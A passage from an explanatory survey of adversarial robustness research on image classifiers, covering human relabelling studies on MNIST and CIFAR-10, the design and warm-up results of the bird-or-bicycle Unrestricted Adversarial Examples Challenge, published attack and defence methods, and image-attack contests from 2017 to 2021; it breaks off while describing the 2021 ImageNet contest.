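Tramèr and colleagues tested this with an automated attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each digit is a 28 by 28 greyscale image with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which models had become robust to large changes, and many researchers considered it close to solved.

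1. Take a random test digit, such as a 1, and the training digits with a chosen different label, such as 7 or 4.
2. Rotate those digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Keep the version that is closest to the 1.
3. Move each pixel of the 1 towards the matching pixel of that version, by at most ε.

Another version of the attack limited how many pixels changed, not how much each one changed. It copied only the groups of pixels that mattered for the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals in an average of about 26 of 784 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

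None of these attacks used a model. Human labels are expensive, so the team collected them once and tested every model on the same images. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as having a new label if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose that label. For 98 of the 100 unaltered digits in the study, everyone who saw the digit gave the same answer, and for the other two more than 90% did.

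| Attack | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| Automated, few pixels | 55% |
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

The automated search clearly misses many label changes that are possible within the ball, since a person with an image editor succeeded more than twice as often at ε = 0.4.

Some of the automated figures may be a little too high. For the attack on few pixels, the paper counts 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55 in their text on an earlier version of the experiment, and 14 instead of 21 for ε = 0.3, although their table has the higher numbers. The higher numbers may include images for which the most common answer was a new label but fell short of 70%. Each altered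 image also received fewer than six judgements on average, since forty people labelled 50 altered digits each, or 2,000 in total.

The researchers then ran six models on the successful images and compared the models' answers with the new human labels. ABS is a model that compares a picture with what it has learned about each digit, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, few pixels |
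|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, largest change 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Adversarially trained, Euclidean distance 2 | 1% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| ABS | 8% | 0% | 14% | 18% | 58% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 8% | 0% | 19% | 27% | 38% |

All six models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On the altered digits, the ordinary network agreed with people most often, even though its robust accuracy is zero. The two models with the highest robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 got all 21 images wrong. Agreement is higher at ε = 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter the model's answer as well as people's.

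The ordinary network's lead is uncertain, since 33% of 21 images is only seven. In the earlier version of the experiment, the ordinary network agreed with people on none of the images at ε = 0.3, so it did no better than the defended ones. Tramèr and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they adversarially trained a series of networks, each with a different ε. Agreement with people fell as the training ε rose, and was already lower than the ordinary network's when the training ε was below 0.1. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of just 6% at 0.3, but still made more errors than the ordinary network on the invariance examples at 0.3, so adversarial training did harm even at a distance where it provided almost no protection.

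### A correct proof with wrong answers

The clearest case is a network that Zhang and others published in 2019, with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 automated images at ε = 0.4, including those that people had not relabelled. The network returned the original label for 96% of the images, but its labels matched people's labels for only 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses among ten digits would.

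The proof is correct, but it concerns the original label rather than the label people give the altered image. People gave new labels to 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand, so a program that always repeated the original label would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. The certified network agreed with people at the same rates. A stronger guarantee of this kind makes a model behave more like that program.

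The handmade images also limit what can be concluded from the certificate. The researcher picked the 50 digits at random, and for 88% of them the ball contained an image that people read as a different digit. The network misclassified nearly all of those images. By the 70% standard, then, the share of test digits with no mistake anywhere in the ball is at most about 12%, although the certified accuracy is 87%. Under a rule requiring unanimity, the share could be higher, because some of the relabelled images would no longer count.

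Tramèr and colleagues use a toy task to explain how a network can be very accurate on ordinary digits while ignoring changes that people notice. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and in a tidy data set its sign matches the first number's in 99% of cases. A classifier that uses only the second number is 99% accurate, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first number flips the true label, so an attacker can always make the classifier wrong.

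MNIST is also a tidy data set, with centred and straightened digits. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel can't remove that clue. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

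### Are digits a special case?

The obvious objection is that norm balls are fine as long as they are small, and the radius ε in this experiment was too large. A change of 0.4 is 102 on the 0–255 scale, almost 13 times the usual limit for colour photographs. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every digit into the same grey square.

Tramèr and colleagues accept that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but they argue that other image collections have the same problem, which will show only once models become robust enough. For instance, a small Euclidean change is enough to paint over a small object in a photograph. They also cite experiments in which a change of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale made a cat look like a shower curtain, and a change of 25 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures. Some developers were already training CIFAR-10 models to ignore changes of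 32.

All of these changes are larger than 8, the limit on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. So in 2020 the reply was mostly a prediction about future models. The trend across training radii supports that prediction, since even conservative values of ε reduced the networks' agreement with people, but those networks also classified only digits.

### Relabelling the leader's errors on CIFAR-10

Four years later, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the usual limit of 8. They built the network that now leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and they wanted to know how much higher the score could go. They trained networks of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

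loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of adjustable weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula gives E = 0.48. In the team's data, accuracy was roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, so even an infinitely large network with unlimited data would reach only about 90%. Another version of the formula gives E = 0.52, which would put the ceiling at about 87%. Both figures are long extrapolations, since the best network trained so far scores 74%.

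To find out where this ceiling might come from, three members of the team gave one of the ten labels to each of the 2,629 attacked test images that their network got wrong, and marked their confidence as low or high. They then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, also labelled the attacked images and got 44% right.

The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had labelled the other 7,371 correctly too, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling for models. The team concluded that about a tenth of the images in the full attacked set no longer fit their original labels.

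That conclusion needs some qualification. People did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, but they still got roughly 300 to 400 of those wrong, because many CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to make out to begin with. They made about 950 errors on the attacked versions, so the attack explains only about six of the 9.5 points they lost. The panel was also small and unusual, with three judges from the team that built the network. The close match between the two ceilings may be partly luck.

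The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers, including GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In about 280 of those (39%), most of the people gave the same label as the network instead of the original, so the attack had apparently changed what the picture showed. The rest showed no clear object.

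The leaderboard counts all 727 as failures of the network. Most should not count as confident mistakes, because either the network gave the label that most people chose or people couldn't agree on a label. When the researchers removed the invalid images, the network's score rose to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. This score is probably too high, because AutoAttack stops once it finds any image that the network gets wrong. For a removed photograph, the same ball may contain another image that still fits the original label and that the network also misclassifies.

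The study implies that 100% is the wrong target for models at the top of the leaderboard. A model that always agreed with people would score about 90% on these images. To score 97%, a model would have to return the original label for many images in which people see something else, so part of its lead would come from invariance examples. The exact score above which higher accuracy means less agreement with people is uncertain, because the attacks differ for each model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks misled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so this score could fall as models improve.

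The current leader is far below that range, and most of its failures are real. Of the 2,629 images, 1,902 passed the validity rule, which is much looser than unanimity. The researchers don't report how many images all three people labelled correctly with high confidence, but there was very likely at least one.

Adversarial training may also teach the error directly. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after the milder attack used in training, looks to people like either a dog or a horse, but training still rewards the answer "horse". They present this as a preliminary observation and don't estimate how often it happens.

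### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments are smaller or address a different question. Fort (2025) describes the most direct one, an informal test during a lecture, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. He attacked a defended model with pixel changes of at most 8 on the 255 scale, then showed the audience two of the images that fooled it and a short list of possible labels. Like the model, most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain. Fort sees this as a sign that the model resembles human vision, but the defence was his own, and he chose both images and limited the answers. Reznik and colleagues caution that images can mislead both people and models even if the two agree only in part.

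Relabelling can also confirm that an attack is fair. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled photographs covered with geometric masks, and they were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty. A model that fails on those photographs has usually failed on something people can recognise. Because the masks are not small changes within a norm ball, the result doesn't help decide which radius is safe.

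*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people noticed the alteration more than 80% of the time when the perturbation limit was 8. People can therefore often see changes of this size, but they may still give the altered image its original label.

Large changes can also remove the label. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 pictures as heavily as possible without changing a network's answer. At Euclidean distances of 12 to 16, five volunteers recognised only 8% to 9% of the pictures, while the network still gave the original label with a confidence of nearly 1. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The volunteers chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time, so most of these pictures have no label and are neither invariance examples nor confident mistakes.

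Despite these experiments, researchers still score models against the original label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) does this for CIFAR-10, so a model loses credit if it correctly follows a change in the true label.

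## The bird-or-bicycle contest

To count confident mistakes directly, researchers have to let attackers leave the norm ball and ask people to judge every new image. In 2018, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain, together with Paul Christiano of OpenAI, designed a contest to do this with pictures of birds and bicycles. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced it on 13 September in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, as a way to encourage and measure progress towards models that make no confident errors. The organisers planned to start with a warm-up, in which they would run three fixed attacks against every entry. Once somebody had conclusively beaten those attacks, they would open the main contest, with human attackers, human judges and prizes.

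### Why birds and bicycles

Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people can do reliably for any image, that existing models already do without error in an ordinary test, and that nobody could solve without machine learning. Reversing a string of letters would fail the last requirement, because it takes one line of ordinary code. They expected that if they chose a task like that and required entrants to use machine learning anyway, the best entries would barely meet whatever definition of machine learning they wrote down.

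The pictures came from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. Several people labelled each one as a bird, a bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious", and the organisers kept only those that everyone agreed were obviously a bird or a bicycle. For example, they excluded a picture of a bird riding a bicycle and an aerial view of a park.

Brown and Olsson said they wanted to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders. Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of a problem. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so a wrong label there may only confuse two similar breeds, whereas nobody mistakes a clear picture of a bird for a bicycle. Success would show less about a model's reliability, because a model that always tells birds from bicycles might still overlook a pedestrian.

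### From entry to prize

The organisers published the rules as a draft and asked for comments. In the version attached to their paper, the contest works as follows.

1. A team submits a model that returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for any image. The team may use any method it likes to decide when to abstain. The code must be readable, and it must process at least one image a minute on a single graphics processor.
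2. The organisers test the model on the eligibility set, a private collection of clean images, and on every adversarial image that attackers have submitted so far. If the model passes, they publish it by the end of the following week.
3. A published model has no prize on it until somebody stakes it. Every few weeks, a review board of researchers stakes the most promising models, which means that it offers a small sum to whoever breaks each one first. A team can also stake its own model by putting up the money, and it gets the money back if the model is never broken.
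4. Attackers receive the trained model, the code that runs it and the code that trained it. Each team may upload up to ten images a day.
5. At the end of every Friday, the organisers collect the week's images and publish them. At least three judges then answer a fixed set of questions to decide whether each image is unambiguous.
6. If the judges accept an image and the model gives it the wrong label, the attackers have broken the model and win the prize. Teams that break the same model in the same week share the money.
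7. Defenders who find the image ambiguous can appeal. The review board then asks more judges or decides for itself. Attackers can appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, since it is usually easier to upload a similar image.
8. The first staked model to survive for 90 days wins half of the prize pool. Before paying, the board examines every image that attackers submitted, in case the judges wrongly rejected one that would have broken the model.

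The other half of the pool goes to attackers. The paper leaves the pool's total for later. A BBC report reprinted by Citi Newsroom put the 90-day prize at a quarter of the pool instead of half. The rules were still open to change, so the organisers may have considered both figures.

Attackers get full access because, if they had to guess how a model works, it could withstand their attacks with none of its errors fixed, as long as those errors were hard to find.

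Attackers with full access can also run millions of pictures through their own copy of the model and upload only clear ones that it gets wrong, so the limit of ten uploads a day mainly saves the judges' time. Even so, a single team could send 900 images in 90 days, and these would need at least 2,700 judgements.

Each new model has to withstand every earlier adversarial image, so the entrance test gets longer every week. But because those images are public, a team can train on them, or make its model abstain on them, without fixing the weakness they exposed. A pass is therefore weak evidence about how the model will handle new images.

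The option to stake one's own model works like a bet. Suppose the stake is $1,000 and the 90-day prize is $50,000 (both sums are invented, since the organisers had not set any). A team comes out ahead on average if its chance of surviving, p, is more than about 2%, because 50,000 × p exceeds 1,000 × (1 − p) once p is above 1/51. Paying the stake would therefore show that a team had some hope for its model, but not necessarily much confidence in it.

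The review board can overrule the judges, decide appeals and withhold prizes from cheaters. To make abuse of these powers less likely, Brown and colleagues barred board members and anyone else associated with the contest from winning. They also promised to publish every image with each judge's answers, and to explain publicly any decision to overrule the judges. Outsiders could then check whether a disputed picture showed a bird.

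### Three versions of the admission rule

To keep out models that always abstain, the contest needs a minimum level of coverage. The paper states this minimum in three ways:

- the model must reach 80% accuracy on the eligibility set;
- it must "obtain perfect accuracy on 80%" of the set;
- it may abstain on at most 20% of the set.

These are different rules. Suppose the eligibility set has 100 images, half of them birds, and "accuracy" means the share of all 100 that the model labels correctly. The second version most naturally means that the model must label at least 80 images and make no errors. Five possible models would fare as follows.

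| Right | Wrong | Abstained | 80% accuracy | Perfect accuracy on 80% | At most 20% abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 84 | 1 | 15 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 79 | 0 | 21 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The model with 50 right and 50 wrong could be a program that calls everything a bird. Such a program would qualify if the only requirement were the limit on abstentions.

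The "perfect accuracy" version is the strictest, followed by 80% accuracy and then the limit on abstentions alone. Any model that passes the first also passes the other two, and any model with 80% accuracy stays within the limit on abstentions, because 80 right answers leave at most 20 images on which to abstain. This order assumes that accuracy is measured over all 100 images. If it covered only the images that the model answers, a model could get four right and one wrong, abstain on the other 95, and still reach 80%, which would defeat the purpose of the rule.

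The discrepancy would matter less in practice than it appears to from the table. A model that deserves to win makes no errors on unambiguous images, so it either answers correctly or abstains on every image in the eligibility set. For such a model, all three versions require at least 80 right answers. They differ only for models that get clean photographs wrong, and an attacker could break those with ordinary pictures. The looser versions would use up some of the organisers' time and perhaps some prize money, but they wouldn't let a bad model win.

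### Abstaining on anything unfamiliar

A model might still exploit the rule, because it has to give an answer for most images in the eligibility set but may abstain on every other image. It could learn what typical photographs of birds and bicycles look like and abstain on everything else, such as a computer rendering, a bird seen from directly below or a bicycle at night.

To guard against the crudest form of this, in which a model memorises the eligibility set, the organisers kept the set private and reserved the right to test on other images. A team that entered often enough could still work out the set's contents from its results, and the paper refers to press coverage of a Baidu team being barred from an AI competition in 2015. The rule on readable code also helps, since a reviewer would probably notice a stored list of pictures.

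The contest still lets a model be cautious in general. Brown and colleagues say explicitly that it may abstain on all adversarial inputs. A self-driving car that slows down when it doesn't recognise something, for example, is behaving sensibly.

Caution is also hard to achieve. The part of the model that decides whether a picture is familiar is itself a classifier, and the attackers have its code, so they can search for a picture that it classifies as familiar but the model mislabels. They can also submit ordinary photographs, most of which the model has to answer. If it answered 80% of them with a selective risk of one in a million, an attacker with 1.25 million new photographs could expect to find one error, which would be enough for the attack to succeed.

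Under this rule, a model that recognises birds in any light and from any angle would win the same prize as one that recognises them only in clear daylight photographs and abstains on the rest. Neither makes confident mistakes, but the first is much more useful. The organisers could have distinguished them by also reporting how often each model abstained on the attackers' unambiguous images.

### The warm-up attacks

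Before offering prizes, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up to try out their software and make sure that some model could beat three known attacks. One was Engstrom and colleagues' grid search over small rotations and shifts. The other two, SPSA and the boundary attack, look for small changes to the pixels without calculating gradients through the network.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is a method for finding the minimum of a function using only the function's values. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) turned it into an attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The attack minimises the margin m(x), which is the model's score for the correct label of an image x minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is below zero when the model gets the image wrong.

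1. Choose a random direction v by assigning +1 or −1 to every pixel value.
2. Run the model on x + δv and on x − δv, where δ is a small number.
3. For each pixel value i, estimate the slope of the margin as gᵢ = [m(x + δv) − m(x − δv)] / (2δvᵢ).
4. Repeat with other random directions and average the estimates.
5. Move the image a little way in the direction that lowers the margin. If this takes it outside the norm ball, move it back to the nearest point inside. Then start again.

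A single estimate is poor because every pixel changes at once, but the errors cancel on average. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with true slopes of 3 and 1. With v = (1, 1), the margin changes at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, so both estimates are 4. With v = (1, −1), it changes at a rate of 3 − 1 = 2, so the estimates are 2 and −2. The averages are 3 and 1, the true slopes. Each direction takes two runs of the model, however many pixels there are. Measuring the slopes one at a time would take about 300,000 runs for a 224 by 224 colour picture.

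Uesato and colleagues used this attack to show that several published defences had only made errors harder to find. Accuracy dropped from 75% to less than 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to zero for one ImageNet defence. An adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the boundary attack, which needs only the model's final answer, whereas SPSA needs its scores. Most attacks start at a photograph and move away from it until the answer changes, but the boundary attack starts far from the photograph and moves closer.

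1. Start from any image that the model doesn't give the photograph's label, such as random static.
2. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the photograph the same.
3. If the model's answer is still wrong for the photograph, take a small step towards the photograph.
4. If the answer is still wrong after that, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the last image that worked. Repeat.

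The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers and gets steadily closer to the photograph. The attack adjusts its step size as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the sideways steps should leave the answer wrong. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. The attack stops when it can no longer bring the image closer to the photograph.

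Brendel and colleagues found that this worked about as well as attacks with full knowledge of the network. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for two attacks that used gradients.

### The scoreboard

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the contest's project page, lists 1,000 test images for SPSA, 1,000 for rotations and shifts, and 100 for the boundary attack. The scoreboard also has a column for common corruptions, such as blur and noise. All scores are accuracies at 80% coverage.

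| Entry | Date | Clean images | Common corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, by Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
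| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, by Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The undefended ImageNet network's accuracy depended heavily on the attack. It made no errors on clean images at this coverage and handled most rotations, but failed almost completely under SPSA. The organisers also set up a warm-up task with two classes of handwritten digits. On that task, an adversarially trained network scored 100% on clean digits, 19.6% under SPSA and zero under the other two attacks.

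Some early figures later changed. An early copy of the project page gives 12.8% under SPSA, instead of 2.5%, for a version of the network trained on birds and bicycles. It also swaps the digit results for the undefended and adversarially trained networks. The later scores are more plausible, since adversarial training should help against small changes.

The phrase "at 80% coverage" could mean two things. If the organisers dropped the 20% of attack images on which a model was least confident, the model could score 100% despite up to 200 errors in a test of 1,000. If they set the confidence threshold on clean images, 100% would mean no confident mistakes in the test. The boundary scores of 4% and 8% make the first reading less likely. If only 80 of 100 images counted, each would be worth 1.25 points, and no whole number of images would give either score. On the second reading, the scoreboard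 doesn't show how many attack images the winning model declined to answer.

Even if a model answered every image, the tests are too small to rule out rare errors. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate on new photographs under the same attack could still be as high as 0.3% after no errors in 1,000 attacks, or 3% after no errors in 100.

### The winning entry

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato worked at DeepMind, and Uesato had led the research that turned SPSA into an attack. Their entry relied on a training method that Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) had developed in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* to address a weakness of adversarial training.

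Searching for a harmful change to each training image takes a lot of computation. A shorter search saves time, but the network can learn to make its loss rise and fall sharply around each image, which makes the gradient a poor guide for the search. The network then looks robust under the short search but fails under a longer one.

Qin and colleagues therefore trained networks to have a loss that changes in nearly a straight line around each training image. If ℓ(x) is the loss and ∇ℓ(x) its gradient, a straight line predicts that a small change δ will alter the loss by δ · ∇ℓ(x). They measured the worst error of this prediction anywhere in the norm ball:

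γ = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|

The actual change in the loss is the predicted change plus the error of the prediction, so

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ.

If both terms on the right are small, no change within the ball can raise the loss by much. Suppose the loss at a photograph of a bird is 0.1, the straight line predicts a rise of at most 0.2, and γ is 0.1. The loss is then at most 0.4 throughout the ball. Since the loss is −log of the probability the network gives the correct label, that probability is at least 67%, and a network with two labels still outputs "bird".

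The training method, the local linearity regulariser, adds both terms to the loss as penalties. The γ penalty is meant to keep the network's errors from becoming hard for attacks to find, while the gradient penalty is meant to reduce the errors themselves. The method does not prove that the network will resist attack on any particular image, because finding γ exactly is about as hard as finding the worst attack. The researchers estimated γ with a search, which can miss the maximum.

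In the experiments, networks trained with one or two search steps had γ values around 10, while those trained with four or more had values around 0.1. This supports the idea that short searches produce jagged losses. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 on the 255 scale, an adversarially trained network scored slightly higher than one trained with the regulariser under a weak attack (57.94% versus 56.44%), but lower under the strongest attack (49.79% versus 52.81%).

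For the contest, Qin and Uesato combined the two methods. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, a short description of their code, they started with an ImageNet network trained with the regulariser and then trained it adversarially on the contest's pictures.

A method that left almost half of CIFAR-10 open to attack achieved a perfect score on birds and bicycles. The contest task is easier because it has two labels instead of ten, clearer pictures and the option to abstain. The result suggests that existing methods can withstand a fixed set of attacks when the task is easy enough, but not that small changes have stopped being a problem on harder tasks.

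### A trivial defence

Brown and colleagues had warned from the beginning that a perfect score in the warm-up might mean very little. To prove it, they wrote a defence that takes only a few lines of code and completely stops SPSA and the boundary attack. It wraps an existing network in two extra steps:

- before the network runs, it adds random noise to the picture, with a standard deviation of 0.05;
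- after the network runs, it replaces the scores with 1 for the highest and 0 for the other.

Rounding the scores makes SPSA fail. Suppose the network gives "bird" a score of 0.93 for x + δv and 0.91 for x − δv. SPSA would use the difference to choose which way to move. After rounding, both scores are 1, so the difference is zero and the attack stays at its starting point.

Rounding has no effect on the boundary attack, which doesn't use the scores, but the noise does. The attack checks whether each new image is on the wrong side of the boundary, and the noise shifts the boundary slightly every time the model runs. The attack may keep an image that the model got wrong only by chance, build its next steps on it, and end up with an image that the model usually gets right.

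The defence needs both parts. Noise alone isn't a reliable protection against SPSA, which Uesato and colleagues had used to lower the accuracy of a defence based on randomness from 36% to less than 1%. The organisers' example shows that the boundary attack, at least in its basic form, doesn't cope better with randomness than other attacks do, although Brendel and colleagues had hoped that attacks using only the final answer would.

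Neither step misleads the grid search over rotations and shifts.

The two extra steps don't make the network better at recognising birds. An attacker who has the code can delete them, attack the network underneath, and send the resulting picture to the full model, where a little noise will often make no difference. The attacker could also leave the defence in place and run it a thousand times on the same picture. If it answers "bird" 930 times, that count recovers the smooth score that rounding removed, and the averaging cancels most of the noise. Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of count for its proofs.

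Uesato and colleagues call this problem obscurity and define it as the difference between a model's true loss under the worst attack and the loss that a particular attack causes. The trivial defence reduces the measured loss but leaves the true loss almost unchanged. If the organisers had added this defence to their undefended ImageNet network, the scores of 1.6% and 4% should both have risen to nearly 100%, even though all the network's errors would have remained.

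There are good reasons to believe Qin and Uesato's entry was better than that. They had trained their network to have a smooth loss, which should make its errors easier to find, and the same method had held up under strong attacks on CIFAR-10. But a model could score well on the scoreboard either because it was robust or because its errors were hard to find. To tell which, the organisers needed attackers who could read the code and adapt to it, which they planned for the second phase.

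### What became of the contest

Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source software includes an April 2020 status notice in its entry *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The organisers wrote that Qin and Uesato had claimed to solve the warm-up. The organisers said they were verifying the claim with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest.

The contest's code last changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025 that shows 19 open issues. By then, the code had moved from Google's account to that of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. An Open Philanthropy grant page names Catherine Olsson as one of two investigators for a $330,000 grant for adversarial robustness research, so she may have taken the project with her.

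Searches have found no record of the two-sided phase, nor of any staked model, image from an attacker, ruling by the judges or prize. The organisers may have held part of it without publishing the results, but the project page still describes the warm-up as under way and the contest as yet to come. It is also unknown why no results have appeared. The only public results come from the fixed attacks. There are none for the most important parts of the design, which are free choice of image, full access to the model and a unanimous human verdict.

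## Image contests that were held, and how their scoring shaped the attacks

The bird-or-bicycle contest stalled at its warm-up, but at least three other image contests finished and named winners. Two of them, held at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in 2017 and 2018, scored small changes to photographs. The third, in 2021, removed the limit on the size of a change and had people judge the results. A norm-ball attack still won, largely because of how the organisers scored entries.

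### The NIPS contests of 2017 and 2018

Google Brain ran the 2017 contest, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 new photographs. Attackers didn't know which models they would face and couldn't test images on them. For each batch of 100 photographs, the organisers limited the change to any pixel value to 4, 8, 12 or 16 on a 255-point scale, and reduced larger changes to that limit. A defence earned a point for each correct label and nothing for a wrong label or no label.

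The organisers ranked defences by their average score over all attacks. Judging from the raw scores, there were 145 attacks, so an attack that broke a model on every photograph would have lowered the model's score by only 0.7 points. The winning defence, from Tsinghua University, averaged 95.3% but labelled only 11.8% of photographs correctly under the attack that hurt it most. The defence with the best worst-case score, 53.6%, came 24th. The winners had trained a network to remove adversarial noise from a picture before classifying it. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences of this type fail against attackers who know about them, but the contest rules excluded such attackers.

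Because they couldn't query the models, attackers relied on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool others too. The same Tsinghua team won both attack tracks with a method that it published as *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). At each step, the attack adds the new gradient of the loss to a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

The attack then moves every pixel a small step up or down, depending on the sign of its entry in g. With μ = 1, as in the contest, earlier gradients count as much as the latest one, so the attack is less likely to rely on quirks of the models it is using. The team ran it on eight networks at once, and the resulting images fooled the defences 78% of the time on average.

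In the 2018 contest, attackers could show a model up to 1,000 images of their own for each photograph, although they saw only the label it returned. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*. The organisers set no limit on the size of a change. They measured how far attackers had to move from each photograph s to fool the model, and gave the model the score

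median over s of [ min over a of ‖ŝₐ − s‖₂ ],

where ŝₐ is the image that attack a found, and a runs over the five best attacks. The minimum makes this a worst case for each photograph, but the median hides the weakest ones. A model could mislabel 200 of the 500 test photographs before any attack, for a distance of zero on each, and still win. Abstaining could only hurt, because the rules counted any legitimate image that a model failed to classify as a success for the attacker.

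The winning defence used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term penalises wrong labels on unaltered photographs, the second penalises any change of answer within the ball, and λ balances the two. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced the method, reports a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up. The second term doesn't use the true label of x′, so it also favours giving the same answer after changes that people would notice.

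The score did not depend on whether people would still give the altered images their original labels. That probably made little difference for most images, since the changes that Brendel and colleagues show are hard to see or too small to mislead anyone. But when attackers had to make the best defences give a particular wrong label, even the smallest changes they found were much larger and contained pieces of the target, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza.

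### The ImageNet contest of 2021

The organisers of the 2021 contest, mainly from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, wanted attackers to make large, visible changes that would fool a model without changing what people recognise in the image. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) give the rules and results in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*. Attackers had to start from given photographs, unlike in the bird-or-bicycle contest, but could alter them in any way.

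The organisers chose 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of which the target models labelled correctly. They divided these 15,000 into three equal sets, one per stage.

1. In the first stage, teams altered 5,000 photographs on their own computers and uploaded the results. The organisers ran three networks on them and calculated a machine score.
2. In the second stage, which lasted seven days, teams altered another 5,000 photographs, and the organisers switched to three larger networks.
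3. The ten teams with the best second-stage scores went through to the final, along with ten that experts picked from further down the list. The finalists handed over their programs, the organisers ran them on the last 5,000 photographs, which they had kept private, and people scored the results.

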